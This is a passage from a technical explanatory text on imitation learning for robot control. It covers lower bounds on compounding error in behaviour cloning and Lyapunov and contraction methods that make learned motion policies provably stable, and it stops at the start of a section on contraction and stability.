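Simchowitz and colleagues achieve this with a pair of two-dimensional systems, each with its own expert. The state has coordinates $p$ and $q$, and the policy adds an input $u$ to the first and $w$ to the second. Their construction has an adjustable parameter, and setting it to 0.4 gives these numbers:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next $p$ | $1.4p+0.6q+u$ | $-0.9p+0.6q+u$ |
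| Next $q$ | $-0.6p+0.2q+w$ | $0.2q+w$ |
| Expert's $u$ | $-1.4p-0.6q$ | $0.9p-0.6q$ |
| Expert's $w$ | $0.6p$ | $0$ |

Both systems are stable without any input. In system A, $p$ would grow by a factor of 1.4 per step on its own, but it pushes $q$ in the opposite direction, and $q$ then pulls $p$ back. Starting from $p=1$ and $q=0$, $p$ rises to about 1.66 and then decays, which the constant $C$ allows. Both systems are also stable under their own experts, which bring $p$ to zero in one step while $q$ shrinks to 0.2 times its previous value at each step.

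Suppose every demonstration starts with $p=0$. Both experts then play $u=-0.6q$ and $w=0$, $p$ stays at zero, and $q$ shrinks identically in both systems. The recordings from the two systems are therefore identical, so the learner could not determine which system it has from any amount of this kind of data.

A linear policy that copies these recordings must use $u=-0.6q+ap$ and $w=bp$, where the data do not determine $a$ and $b$. The term $-0.6q$ cancels the influence of $q$ on $p$, including the influence that kept system A stable. Each step then multiplies $p$ by $1.4+a$ in system A and by $-0.9+a$ in system B. System A is stable only if $a$ lies between $-2.4$ and $-0.4$, and system B only if it lies between $-0.1$ and $1.9$, so no value of $a$ stabilizes both. At the best compromise, $a=-0.25$, the magnitude of $p$ grows by 15% per step in both systems, and a disturbance of 0.001 exceeds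 1 after 50 steps. Each expert would also fail in the other's system, where the magnitude of $p$ would grow by a factor of 2.3 per step.

Playing no input at all would keep both systems safe, but it would not be imitation, because it leaves out the demonstrated $-0.6q$.

Proving the theorem from this pair requires two more ingredients. Something must push the learner off the line $p=0$, and in a purely linear problem nothing would, since a few exact demonstrations determine the expert's actions on that line. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore start half of the demonstrations in a separate region, where the expert's first action is a complicated function $g$ of the state. That action takes the expert exactly to $p=0$, but the learner has only an estimate $\hat g$, so its regression error puts it at $p=g-\hat g$.

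Near the origin, a smooth policy behaves almost like a linear one, so if it copies the expert along the $q$ axis, the same conflict over $a$ arises.

### The bound for simple policies

The theorem grants the learner a great deal:

- The dynamics and the expert are deterministic and smooth, with no abrupt changes, and the demonstrations contain no recording noise.
- The system is exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable, both open loop and under the expert.
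- The supervised problem is learnable. From $n$ demonstrations, some algorithm reaches an expected on-expert error of at most a constant times $\epsilon_n=n^{-s/k}$, where $k$ and $s$ are whole numbers that set the difficulty of $g$.

In return, it places three conditions on the policy, and Simchowitz and colleagues call a policy that meets them *simple*. The policy must depend only on the current state, its average action must vary smoothly with that state, and any randomness it adds must have the same distribution in every state. Ordinary regression networks with smooth activations meet these conditions, with or without Gaussian noise of fixed size. The learner does not know the dynamics and cannot try anything out before deployment.

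Then for every algorithm that returns simple policies, there is a system and expert in the family for which the expected extra cost over $H$ steps is at least

$$C_2\,\min\{1.05^{H}\epsilon_n,\;1/(ML^2)\}.$$

$L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how sharply curved the policy's average action may be, and $C_2$ depends only on $k$ and $s$. The factor $1.05^H$ starts small but passes 1,000 after 142 steps. Reducing $\epsilon_n$ to a tenth delays the same error by only about 47 steps. When $k=s=2$, $\epsilon_n=1/n$, so this reduction takes ten times as many demonstrations. The cap $1/(ML^2)$ exists because a learner can also keep the system stable by deliberately departing from the demonstrations, at the expense of a fixed error. A policy with sharper bends can do this with less error.

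The bound applies to the trained policy regardless of the training method, so it covers both behaviour cloning and methods that infer the expert's goals from the same recordings. It even covers offline reinforcement learning with full knowledge of the cost, as long as the result is a simple policy. A companion theorem shows that the large average cost does not come from a few rare runs. On the bad system, the cost exceeds a similar threshold with at least a fixed probability, while the expert's cost is always zero.

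### Why the bound needs each condition on the policy

Simchowitz and colleagues use a smaller example to show what happens without these conditions. A system follows $x_{t+1}=\pm1.2\,x_t+u_t$, and the learner does not know the sign. (They allow any factor above 1 in place of 1.2.) Any linear policy $u=kx$ makes the size of $x$ grow by a factor of at least 1.2 per step for one of the two signs. Adding fixed-size noise does not help, because two runs that receive the same noise still separate at that rate.

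A policy with a clock can alternate between $u=-1.2x$ and $u=+1.2x$. If it starts at $x=0.001$ with the wrong sign, the error grows to 0.0024, twice what it would be with no action, and the next step brings $x$ to exactly zero. A policy without a clock can get the same effect by choosing the sign based on the size of $x$, switching between ever narrower bands of $|x|$ near zero. But its output then jumps infinitely often near the origin, so the policy is no longer smooth.

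The policy can also choose between the two reactions at random, with equal probability. After $t$ steps, $x$ is nonzero with probability only $2^{-t}$, but in those runs it has grown by a factor of $2.4^t$, so the average distance still grows exponentially. If the damage in any run is capped at 1, however, the average damage never exceeds about 0.004. This random choice violates the condition on randomness because the two options are further apart when $x$ is larger.

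For this reason, the result for general random policies is weaker. Simchowitz and colleagues prove it for policies with a smooth average and randomness that is not too concentrated, which includes most mixtures of several actions. The error still grows at least like $1.05^H\epsilon_n$, but the lower bound stops rising at $\epsilon_n^{\,r}$, for some exponent $r$ below 1. If $r$ were 0.9 and $\epsilon_n$ were one in a million, the bound would level off at about four in a million. More data would still drive the error to zero, but more slowly. The proof also uses a cost measure that gives extra weight to rare, bad runs. The weakening is unavoidable for this construction, since a version of the coin toss performs about that well.

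But if the system may be unstable without the expert, the extra cost can reach a constant times $\min\{2^H\epsilon_n,1\}$ for any policy, even one that remembers its whole history and tries to identify the system as it goes. The one-dimensional puzzle doesn't contradict this, because the theorem needs many dimensions in which the learner can be wrong. Its horizon must satisfy $H\le\frac12e^{d/8}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the state, so a 100-step task needs at least 43 dimensions.

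### A simulation of the construction

Simchowitz and colleagues also built a four-dimensional version of their stable construction, using the expert and dynamics of system A with a milder parameter, 1/8, and a random neural network as $g$. They trained every method on 8,192 demonstrations with five random seeds, and ran each trained policy from 16 starting states for up to 32 steps. They measured the largest deviation along $p$, which the expert keeps at zero.

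They compared regression with *diffusion policy*, which uses a network to turn random noise into an action over many small steps and can therefore represent several distinct actions for one state. Regression showed strong compounding error. Its deviation in rollouts even increased during training while its loss on held-out demonstrations fell, as one would expect if a closer copy cancels more of the system's natural stability. In the linear pair with this parameter, a policy that copies the demonstrated reaction to $q$ and ignores $p$ makes $p$ grow by a factor of 1.125 per step, or about 43-fold over 32 steps.

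Diffusion policy did better than regression. It improved further when it predicted chunks of four or eight actions and executed them open loop, and the error then did not grow exponentially. Replica noising, which augments the data with random noise, also beat plain regression.

Random inputs did better than all the learned policies. They caused larger deviations at first, but the deviations did not accumulate. The comparison favours random inputs, because the measure covers only $p$ and does not penalise a policy for failing to copy the expert's other actions. The result still confirms that the learned feedback caused the growth, which the system would not have produced on its own. The simulation tests a system designed to be difficult, so it cannot show how often ordinary robot tasks behave this way.

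### From the worst case to real tasks

The lower bounds imply that each learner does badly on at least one system in the family, but the same learner may do well on others. In the pair above, a policy with $a=-1$ fails in system B but works in system A. The bounds also don't imply that robot tasks resemble the family, and Foster and colleagues' simulated walker evidently did not.

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured how action errors spread in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At each tested state, Goyal disturbed one action by roughly the policy's typical error, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and tracked the distance from the undisturbed run. Over 24 steps, the distance clearly shrank by at least half in only 0% to 5.5% of states and clearly grew to at least double in 3% to 31%, depending on the task and the source of the states.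 In the rest, the change was too small or too uncertain to classify.

Errors also rarely contracted when the policy chose a new action at every step, but most of their growth came early and then flattened. In the Lift task, errors clearly grew from 70% of demonstrated states over 8 steps, but from only 21% over 24. Some of the early growth may reflect the time the arm takes to carry out the disturbed command. These tasks fit neither assumption well, because errors rarely fade as open-loop stability would require, but they also don't keep multiplying.

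How fast errors grow can also depend on what the actions control. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) study deterministic systems and track the gap between the learner's state and the expert's. After each step, the gap is at most its previous size plus the difference between the two actions. If the policy's reaction to the state makes the actions differ by as much as the current gap $g$, plus an on-expert error $\epsilon$, the gap can grow to $2g+\epsilon$ in one step. They construct a case in which the total loss grows like $2^H\epsilon$. That case involves one particular bad learner, whereas Simchowitz and colleagues prove that all simple learners fail. If the action is instead an absolute position that the arm reaches within one step, the old gap no longer carries over separately, so the gap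 grows only from $g$ to $g+\epsilon$ and the total loss grows like $H^2\epsilon$.

The restriction to simple policies excludes several that engineers use, including diffusion policies, policies that output action chunks, and policies that sort actions into bins. Many vision-language-action models use bins and predict each one as if it were a word. This makes the actions discrete, so the log-loss bound applies again. However, the robot carries out a representative action from each bin, which differs slightly from the expert's.

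*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that rounding errors of size $\epsilon_q$ add at most about $H^2\epsilon_q$ to the loss if the system is open-loop stable and the expert acts partly at random, so that nearby states lead to nearly the same action probabilities. A deterministic expert almost never meets this smoothness condition, because even a tiny change in state changes its exact action. For deterministic experts, Cao and Xie offer a relaxed condition that ignores small differences between actions. It works with evenly sized bins, but only if the expert reacts weakly to the state.

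In the one-dimensional example, where a constant input error $\delta$ can shift the state by up to $10\delta$, their condition requires a reaction of less than 0.1 per unit of $x$. A reaction that weak could not destabilise the system even with the wrong sign. The expert's reaction is 0.4, so the bound gives no useful limit. Bins that a network learns from data can be worse. Cao and Xie construct a stable system where such bins have a tiny average error in the expert's states, but the policy obtained by rounding the expert's actions to these bins loses an amount proportional to the horizon, even with unlimited data.

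The lower bounds also assume demonstrations that leave some directions unexplored. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth when the demonstrated states are spread widely enough, even if the system is unstable without the expert. Deliberately disturbing the expert can provide some of this spread.

Finally, the exponential growth depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. If it knew them, and knew that the expert keeps the system stable, it could search only among policies that also keep it stable, and its errors would not grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues caution that this search may be computationally inefficient. In the pair, a learner that knew the system was A could restrict $a$ to values between $-2.4$ and $-0.4$. The demonstrations would still not reveal the expert's value of $-1.4$, but any value in that range would bring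 $p$ back to zero.

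## Guaranteed arrival at the goal: Lyapunov stability

We rarely know exactly how a robot and the objects around it will respond, but we do know how a dynamical-system policy's planned position will move, because the fitted vector field $f$ defines that motion. In 2011, Khansari-Zadeh and Billard used this to build SEDS (Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems), whose fitted policies reach the goal from every starting point. They proved this using a technique that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed in the 1890s.

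### Why a falling quantity forces arrival

Let $x^*$ be the goal, with $f(x^*)=0$ so that a robot at the goal stays there. The goal is *stable* if trajectories that start near it stay near it. Formally, for every distance $\varepsilon>0$ there is a distance $\delta>0$ such that any trajectory starting within $\delta$ of the goal stays within $\varepsilon$ of it. The goal is *asymptotically stable* if it is stable and nearby trajectories converge to it, and *globally* asymptotically stable if it is stable and trajectories from every starting point converge to it.

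Convergence does not imply stability. Suppose a robot joint can turn all the way round and its angle follows $d\theta/dt=1-\cos\theta$. The velocity is zero at the goal $\theta=0$ and positive everywhere else, so the joint ends up at the goal from any angle. But a slight push past the goal sends it through a full turn before it comes back.

Checking these definitions directly would mean computing every trajectory. Lyapunov's method needs only a function $V$ that assigns a number to each position and meets three conditions:

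- $V(x^*)=0$, and $V(x)>0$ everywhere else.
- $V$ falls along every trajectory, so $dV/dt=\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)<0$ at every point except the goal. Here $\nabla V$ is the gradient, which points in the direction in which $V$ rises fastest.
- $V(x)$ grows without bound as $x$ moves away from the goal in any direction.

The proof starts from the fact that $V$ keeps falling along a trajectory but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit $c$. If $c$ were positive, the trajectory would stay among the points where $V$ lies between $c$ and its starting value $V_0$. These points form a closed, bounded set that does not contain the goal. On this set the continuous function $dV/dt$ has a largest value, and since $dV/dt$ is negative throughout the set, this value is some $-a<0$. After a time longer than $V_0/a$, $V$ would be negative, which is impossible. So $c=0$, and the trajectory converges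 to the goal, the only point where $V$ is zero. The goal is also stable, because a trajectory that starts where $V$ is small cannot reach points where $V$ is larger.

Without the third condition, $V$ could level off far from the goal, and a trajectory might run off to infinity while $V$ fell from 3 to 2, for example. If the first two conditions hold only in some region around the goal, the same argument proves local stability. The guarantee then applies to trajectories that start inside a closed level curve of $V$ that lies entirely within the region.

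For the pen that follows $du/dt=-u$ and $dv/dt=-3v$, the squared distance $V=u^2+v^2$ is a Lyapunov function, since $dV/dt=-2u^2-6v^2$ is negative everywhere except at the goal. No function meets this condition for the slightly altered field with a second resting point at $(10,0)$, because the velocity there is zero, which makes $dV/dt$ zero for every $V$.

### How SEDS builds the guarantee in

SEDS describes the recorded positions and velocities with a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model made of a few overlapping clouds of points. Cloud $k$ yields a linear vector field $A_kx+b_k$, in which the matrix $A_k$ expresses how velocity varies with position inside the cloud. It also yields a weight $h_k(x)$, which depends on how well the cloud accounts for position $x$. The weights are positive and add up to 1 at every point, and the policy is the weighted mix

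$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}h_k(x)\,(A_kx+b_k).$$

An ordinary fit of this model guarantees nothing, even if each linear field is stable on its own. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard give an example with the goal at the origin and

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-10\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-10&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Under either field alone, every trajectory spirals into the goal at the origin. The equal average of the two fields has a matrix with $-1$ on the diagonal and $-4.5$ off it. At $(1,-1)$, its velocity is $(3.5,-3.5)$, which points directly away from the goal.

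SEDS prevents this with two constraints on every cloud:

$$b_k=-A_kx^*,\qquad A_k+A_k^{\top}\prec 0 .$$

The first constraint makes every linear field zero at the goal. The second means that the matrix $A_k+A_k^\top$ is *negative definite*, or equivalently that $e^\top A_ke<0$ for every nonzero vector $e$. If $e=x-x^*$ is the robot's displacement from the goal, cloud $k$ gives the velocity $A_ke$, and the second constraint requires this velocity to point at least partly towards the goal. Both matrices in the example violate this constraint, since $e^\top A_ke=7$ for each when $e=(1,-1)$.

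Now take half the squared distance to the goal, $V=\tfrac12\lVert e\rVert^2$. Along any trajectory,

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=e^\top f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}h_k(x)\,e^\top A_ke<0 ,$$

because every weight is positive and every other factor is negative. All three Lyapunov conditions hold, so the robot converges to the goal from everywhere. The demonstrations appear nowhere in this proof, and the guarantee therefore holds however few or poor they are.

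A solver searches for the mix that fits the demonstrations most accurately while satisfying the constraints. This problem is non-convex, so the solver may return a mediocre solution. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard ran it from three or four initial guesses and kept the best result. A mediocre solution is less accurate, but the guarantee still holds as long as the solution meets the constraints.

### What the constraint costs in accuracy

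SEDS can only represent motions whose distance to the goal falls at every moment. Suppose the goal is at the origin and a demonstrator passes through $(1,0)$ with velocity $(0.5,1)$. The squared distance rises at the rate $2(1\cdot0.5+0\cdot1)=1$. Under SEDS this rate must be negative, so the first component of the policy's velocity at $(1,0)$ must be below zero. The policy's velocity is therefore off by at least 0.5 at this point, and more demonstrations of the same motion cannot remove this error.

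Many ordinary motions, such as reaching around an object or writing a curved letter, lead away from the goal for a while. *Learning Lyapunov-Stable Polynomial Dynamical Systems through Imitation* (Abyaneh and Lin, 2023) identifies such motions as the main weakness of SEDS. On a long wave-shaped motion of a simulated arm, SEDS had a mean squared error of 0.234, compared with 0.145 for LPV-DS, a less restrictive stable method. On a pick-and-place motion, SEDS had the lower error, 0.094 compared with 0.188 for LPV-DS.

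An unconstrained behaviour-cloning network did far worse than either, with errors of 1.650 and 0.725. The constraint thus reduces accuracy relative to the best possible fit, but not necessarily relative to what an unconstrained network learns from a few demonstrations, because it also excludes many bad fits.

### Other measures of distance

Lyapunov's theorem doesn't require $V$ to be the distance to the goal. Later methods learn a $V$ that fits the demonstrations, so a trajectory can move away from the goal while $V$ still decreases.

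The linear parameter-varying dynamical system (LPV-DS) goes back to Figueroa and Billard's *A Physically-Consistent Bayesian Non-Parametric Mixture Model for Dynamical System Learning* (2018). It keeps the weighted mix of linear fields. *Scalable Learning of High-Dimensional Demonstrations* (Agrawal, Kussaba and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as replacing squared distance with $V=x^\top Px$, where the goal is at the origin and the matrix $P$ is fitted together with the $A_k$. The constraint becomes $A_k^\top P+PA_k\prec0$, which is the SEDS constraint if $P$ is the identity matrix.

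The level curves of this $V$ are ellipses rather than circles. For example, with $V=u^2-1.6uv+v^2$, the velocity $(0.5,1)$ at $(1,0)$ lowers $V$ at a rate of 0.6, so the policy can reproduce that velocity exactly.

Ellipses centred on the goal are still restrictive. Suppose a winding demonstration crosses the horizontal axis at $(2,0)$ with velocity $(0.5,-1)$ and later at $(1,0)$ with velocity $(0.5,1)$. For any $P$, the gradient of $V$ has the same direction at both points, and no direction it can take makes $V$ decrease along both velocities.

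The extra freedom also makes the fit harder, because the unknown $P$ multiplies the unknown $A_k$. In both of Agrawal and colleagues' tests on seven-joint motions, the solver for standard LPV-DS failed to produce a stable policy. They obtained one by fitting groups of joints separately and then combining the groups' Lyapunov functions into one, which took 101 seconds in one test and 146 in the other.

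Abyaneh and Lin use polynomials for both the policy and $V$. Their solver searches for a way to write $V$ and $-dV/dt$ as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. Higher degrees fit more complex motions, but Abyaneh and Lin report that very complex policies can violate the stability conditions, often because of poorly chosen settings for the fit or the solver. Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* that some globally stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function.

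#### Neural Lyapunov functions

Abyaneh, Sosa Guzmán and Lin (2024), in *Globally Stable Neural Imitation Policies*, use neural networks for both parts and call the method SNDS (Stable Neural Dynamical Systems). One network proposes a velocity $\hat\pi(x)$ without any restriction. Another computes a convex function $V$, meaning one shaped like a bowl without dents. Wherever the proposed velocity would raise $V$, SNDS removes the part responsible:

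$$\pi(x)=\hat\pi(x)-\nabla V(x)\,\frac{\max\bigl(0,\;\nabla V(x)\cdot\hat\pi(x)\bigr)}{\lVert\nabla V(x)\rVert^2}.$$

The two networks train together, so $V$ can adapt to the demonstrations. *Single-Shot Learning of Stable Dynamical Systems for Long-Horizon Manipulation Tasks* (2024) uses SNDS for longer tasks and relies on its convergence to a specified goal from any starting state.

As printed, however, the formula prevents $V$ from increasing but does not force it to decrease. Let $V=u^2+v^2$, and let the first network output the velocity $(0.5u-v,\;u+0.5v)$, which at $(1,0)$ is again $(0.5,1)$. The corrected velocity is $(-v,u)$, so the robot circles the goal forever at a constant distance. The published proof assumes that $V$ strictly decreases, but the formula does not guarantee this at states where it corrects the network.

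SNDS adapts a method that required $V$ to fall at a rate proportional to $V$. Abyaneh, Sosa Guzmán and Lin dropped this requirement as too restrictive, but doing so also removed the safety margin. Replacing the numerator with $\max(0,\nabla V\cdot\hat\pi+\alpha V)$ for a small positive $\alpha$ would restore the margin.

Their formula for $V$ also has a gap. It is $V(x)=\hat v(x)-\hat v(x^*)+\delta\lVert x-x^*\rVert^2$, where $\hat v$ is the convex network and $\delta$ is a small positive number. $V$ can be negative if the lowest point of $\hat v$ is not at the goal $x^*$, and convexity doesn't guarantee that it is. The trained policy they plot for a handwriting motion still converges, so these gaps affect what the proof establishes rather than how the method usually behaves.

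Even with both repairs, a policy with a convex $V$ can never move directly away from the goal, as a hook-shaped demonstration might, because $V$ rises along every straight line leading away from the goal.

#### Bending the space

*Euclideanizing Flows* (Rana, Li and colleagues, 2020) removes this restriction by warping space instead of designing $V$. A *diffeomorphism* $\psi$ is a smooth, invertible map whose inverse is also smooth, like stretching a rubber sheet without tearing or folding it. It maps each position $x$ to a point $y=\psi(x)$ in a second space, where the motion follows a straight line to $\psi(x^*)$ at constant speed. The inverse map turns these lines into curves that all end at $x^*$. Along each curve, $V(x)=\lVert\psi(x)-\psi(x^*)\rVert^2$ falls because it is the squared distance to the goal in the second space.

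Learning then means finding a $\psi$ that turns the lines into the demonstrated curves. To keep $\psi$ invertible, Rana and colleagues build it from ten invertible layers. Each layer leaves half of the coordinates unchanged and uses them to compute how far to stretch and shift the other half. The output still contains the unchanged half, so one can recompute the stretch and shift and undo them exactly.

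A single shift can produce a motion that SEDS cannot represent. Let $\psi(u,v)=(u,\;v-\sin 3u)$. The straight line from $(2,0)$ to the origin in the second space corresponds to the wave $v=\sin 3u$ in the original plane. As $u$ falls from 0.8 to 0.6 along this wave, the distance to the goal rises from about 1.05 to 1.14.

In principle, a diffeomorphism can straighten any smooth demonstration that never crosses itself. So when accuracy and stability conflict for a single such demonstration, the cause is the restricted choice of $V$, not stability itself. A diffeomorphism can't straighten demonstrations that cross, and Rana and colleagues attribute most of their unusually large errors on the handwriting data to such crossings.

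Abyaneh and Lin trained Euclideanizing flows on an N-shaped motion and found that some trajectories did not reliably reach the goal. They don't identify the cause, but it may be numerical error. The theorem describes exact trajectories, whereas a simulation moves in finite steps through a space that may be strongly distorted.

### By design, by checking or by penalty

Euclideanizing flows build the guarantee into the architecture. The map is invertible for any weights, so in exact arithmetic every trajectory reaches the goal, even if training stops early or goes badly. *End-to-End Stable Imitation Learning via Autonomous Neural Dynamic Policies* (2023) presents another family of neural policies that are always asymptotically stable, and tests them on tasks that include camera images. SEDS instead restricts the parameters, and anyone can check its guarantee after the fit by computing the eigenvalues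 of a few small matrices.

A training penalty is much weaker. It increases the loss whenever $V$ fails to fall at a sampled point, but the optimiser can leave violations in place if that gives a closer fit. Control theorists call this a soft constraint. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that soft constraints permit violations but penalise them. Even a policy with no violations at the sampled points may have some in between.

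Binny and colleagues train one network as the policy, another as $V$ and a third to keep the robot away from obstacles, using a loss that penalizes violations of the required conditions. They state that this training alone guarantees nothing. A large margin at some points can even offset violations at others in the loss. After training, they check new random points, add any that violate the conditions to the training data and train again, repeating this until a fresh sample contains no violations.

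Sampling of this kind cannot cover every point, which an exact check must do. Some programs either find a violation or prove that none exists, but Binny and colleagues note that these programs do not scale to deep networks. One can also check a fine grid and bound how much the conditions can change between neighbouring grid points. With 200 points along each dimension, the grid has 40,000 points in the plane but more than $10^{16}$ for a seven-joint arm.

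Their final step is therefore a statistical check called conformal prediction, which scores each point in another random sample by how badly it violates the conditions. This gives at least 99% confidence that at least 99% of points in the workspace satisfy them. A sample of 459 points with no violations is enough, because such a sample would occur less than 1% of the time if more than 1% of points in the workspace violated the conditions.

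Binny and colleagues describe the result as formally verified, but a proof of convergence needs the conditions to hold at every point. Their two-dimensional workspace is a 2 by 2 square, so a 0.2 by 0.2 patch is 1% of its area. If the conditions fail in such a patch, the robot could stall there, and the patch could lie next to the goal, where every successful trajectory has to pass. For a robot with seven joints, a block containing 1% of the volume can be more than half as wide as the workspace in every direction.

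The guarantee is also only local, because the check covers a bounded workspace and a trajectory can leave it while $V$ is still falling. Convergence is therefore guaranteed only from a region of unknown size around the goal. Binny and colleagues acknowledge this and contrast their method with an earlier polynomial method, which offers absolute, global guarantees. The polynomial method found no satisfactory policy for two of their eight handwriting motions, whose demonstrations ran into obstacles.

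### What arrival leaves open

A policy that ignores the demonstrations and heads straight for the goal from every state is globally asymptotically stable, so the stability theorem doesn't guarantee that a policy resembles the demonstrator. Any resemblance comes from fitting the policy to the demonstrations.

The route can also be very bad. Consider the field

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-0.1u+10v,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-0.1v ,$$

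with the goal at the origin. From $(0,1)$, the trajectory is $u=10te^{-0.1t}$ and $v=e^{-0.1t}$. The robot starts one unit from the goal, travels out to about $u=37$ at time 10, and is not back within one unit until about time 65. If a unit is 10 centimetres, the plan takes the hand 3.7 metres away from a goal that was 10 centimetres away. The function $V=u^2+10{,}000v^2$ satisfies all of Lyapunov's conditions, so the goal is globally asymptotically stable.

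SEDS could not produce this motion, because its constraint makes the distance to the goal fall at every moment. The planned position therefore never gets further from the goal than it was at the start. The same constraint rules out the demonstrated velocity at $(1,0)$, but methods that relax it no longer prevent large excursions. LPV-DS, for example, could learn exactly this field.

Some formulations do limit the excursion. Agrawal and colleagues require $V$ to lie between $a\lVert x\rVert^2$ and $b\lVert x\rVert^2$ for positive constants $a$ and $b$, and to fall at a rate of at least $\xi V$. It follows that

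$$\lVert x(t)\rVert\le\sqrt{b/a}\;e^{-\xi t/2}\,\lVert x(0)\rVert .$$

In the example, $a=1$, $b=10{,}000$ and $\xi=0.1$. The bound proves only that the robot stays within 100 units and is back within one unit by time 92, which is a weak guarantee. A user could tighten the bound by requiring a smaller ratio $b/a$, but at a ratio of 1, $V$ is proportional to squared distance, and the accuracy problem of SEDS returns.

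Even when the distance falls throughout, the robot can approach the goal in an unsuitable way. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard guided an industrial arm through six demonstrations of putting a block into a container. When the arm started to the left of the container, it went around and approached from the right. They had expected it to take the shortest path, and they attribute the detour to the lack of demonstrations in that area. After they added some, the arm took a more sensible route.

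The theorem also gives no time limit for reaching the goal. An asymptotically stable motion approaches the goal but may never reach it exactly, so in practice arrival means coming within some tolerance. With SEDS, the distance shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ depends on the fitted matrices, but the constraints only require $\lambda$ to be positive. A hand that starts 50 centimetres away is guaranteed to be within 5 millimetres after 4.6 seconds if $\lambda$ is 1 per second, but only after almost eight minutes if $\lambda$ is 0.01 per second.

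Jahn, Wörgötter and Kulvicius (2022), in *Comparison of Motion Encoding Frameworks on Human Manipulation Actions*, measured how often SEDS arrives on time. They recorded 7,652 hand movements by 12 people, such as placing a block on a table or in a bowl. For each person, they fitted policies to some movements and predicted others with different start or end points. A prediction counted as on time if it came within 5 millimetres of the target in 72.5% to 138% of the time the person took. They set the upper limit at 138% because, in 95% of cases, a person's slowest repetition took less than 38% longer than their fastest.

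| Predicted movement | On time, one model size | On time, at least one of the sizes |
|---|---|---|
| between two demonstrated ones | 49% to 61% | 88% |
| beyond the demonstrated ones | 35% to 44% | 73% |
| any, using nearly all other demonstrations | 46% to 55% | 80% |

The right-hand column is optimistic, because a user who doesn't know the correct duration can't tell which model size to trust. One predicted movement took 1.28 seconds, while the person took 0.74. The solver failed in 4% to 29% of cases, depending on the test and the model size, so part of the shortfall comes from the fit rather than from motion that was too slow or too fast. Movement primitives have an internal clock, so they arrive at a set time if nothing disturbs them.

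In some reaching tasks, the arm only has to arrive, and a strange route does no harm if the space around it is empty and there is no deadline. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard had an arm put a saucer on a tray and then a cup on the saucer. They moved the target two seconds into each motion, and the arm still reached it. The guarantee is useful here because it prevents the arm from stopping short or diverging from the target, whatever the disturbance does to the planned position. But if the route and timing were irrelevant, a straight line to the goal would work without any demonstrations. People usually record demonstrations because the route or the timing matters.

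A task made up of several motions can also fail even when every motion converges. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard split picking and placing into separate motions for reaching the object, carrying it to its destination and returning. They did not teach the robot to grasp, and positioned the blocks so that grasping them was easy. If the gripper misses a block, the second motion still converges and brings the empty gripper to the container.

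## Guaranteed convergence of trajectories on one another: contraction

Global asymptotic stability guarantees that every trajectory converges to the goal, but not by what route, so a robot that starts two centimetres from a demonstrated starting point may move completely differently from the demonstration. *Contraction* guarantees that trajectories also converge on one another. If a policy reproduces a demonstration well from the demonstrated start, rollouts from other starts will therefore approach that rollout while the motion is still under way.

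### Gaps that close exponentially

A vector field $f$ is contracting if there are constants $\gamma>0$ and $\alpha\ge 1$ such that any two of its trajectories satisfy

$$\lVert x_a(t)-x_b(t)\rVert\le\alpha\,e^{-\gamma t}\,\lVert x_a(0)-x_b(0)\rVert .$$

The *contraction rate* $\gamma$ determines how fast the gap between two trajectories closes, and the *overshoot constant* $\alpha$ limits how much the gap may grow first. Suppose two rollouts start 10 centimetres apart and $\gamma$ is 1 per second. After three seconds, they are guaranteed to be within half a centimetre of each other if $\alpha=1$, but only within about 10 centimetres if $\alpha=20$.

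Nobody can check every pair of trajectories, but Lohmiller and Slotine, in *On Contraction Analysis for Non-linear Systems* (1998), gave a condition on single points. It uses the *Jacobian* $J(x)$, the matrix that describes how the velocity changes when the position changes slightly. If $\delta$ is the tiny gap between two neighbouring trajectories, then $d\delta/dt=J(x)\,\delta$, and so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\lVert\delta\rVert^2=2\,\delta^\top J(x)\,\delta .$$

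If the right-hand side is at most $-2\gamma\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ at every position and for every $\delta$, neighbouring trajectories approach each other at rate $\gamma$ or faster. This condition is equivalent to the symmetric part of the Jacobian, $\tfrac12(J+J^\top)$, having no eigenvalue above $-\gamma$ at any position. The same rate holds for trajectories that start far apart. If every point on the straight line between their starting points follows the field, each short piece of the resulting curve shrinks at rate $\gamma$ or faster, and so does its total length. The distance between the two trajectories can't exceed that length, which initially equals the distance between the starting points. This proves contraction with $\alpha=1$.

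A field can fail this test and still contract. *Learning Neural Contracting Dynamics* (Jaffe, Davydov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example $du/dt=-u+4v$, $dv/dt=-v$. Two trajectories that start one unit apart in the $v$ direction separate to about 1.5 units before they converge. If we instead measure distance as $\sqrt{u^2+16v^2}$, the gap shrinks at a rate of at least 0.5 from the start. This distance is between one and four times the ordinary one, so the field contracts in ordinary distance with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\alpha=4$.

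In general, one can measure the gap by $\delta^\top M(x)\,\delta$, where the matrix $M$, the *contraction metric*, may vary with position. The condition becomes

$$MJ+J^\top M+\dot M\preceq-2\gamma M ,$$

where $\dot M$ is the rate at which $M$ changes along the trajectory. If the eigenvalues of $M$ stay between two positive numbers $a$ and $b$, the field contracts in ordinary distance with $\alpha=\sqrt{b/a}$. A strongly distorted metric therefore means a large overshoot constant.

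### Contraction and stability at the goal

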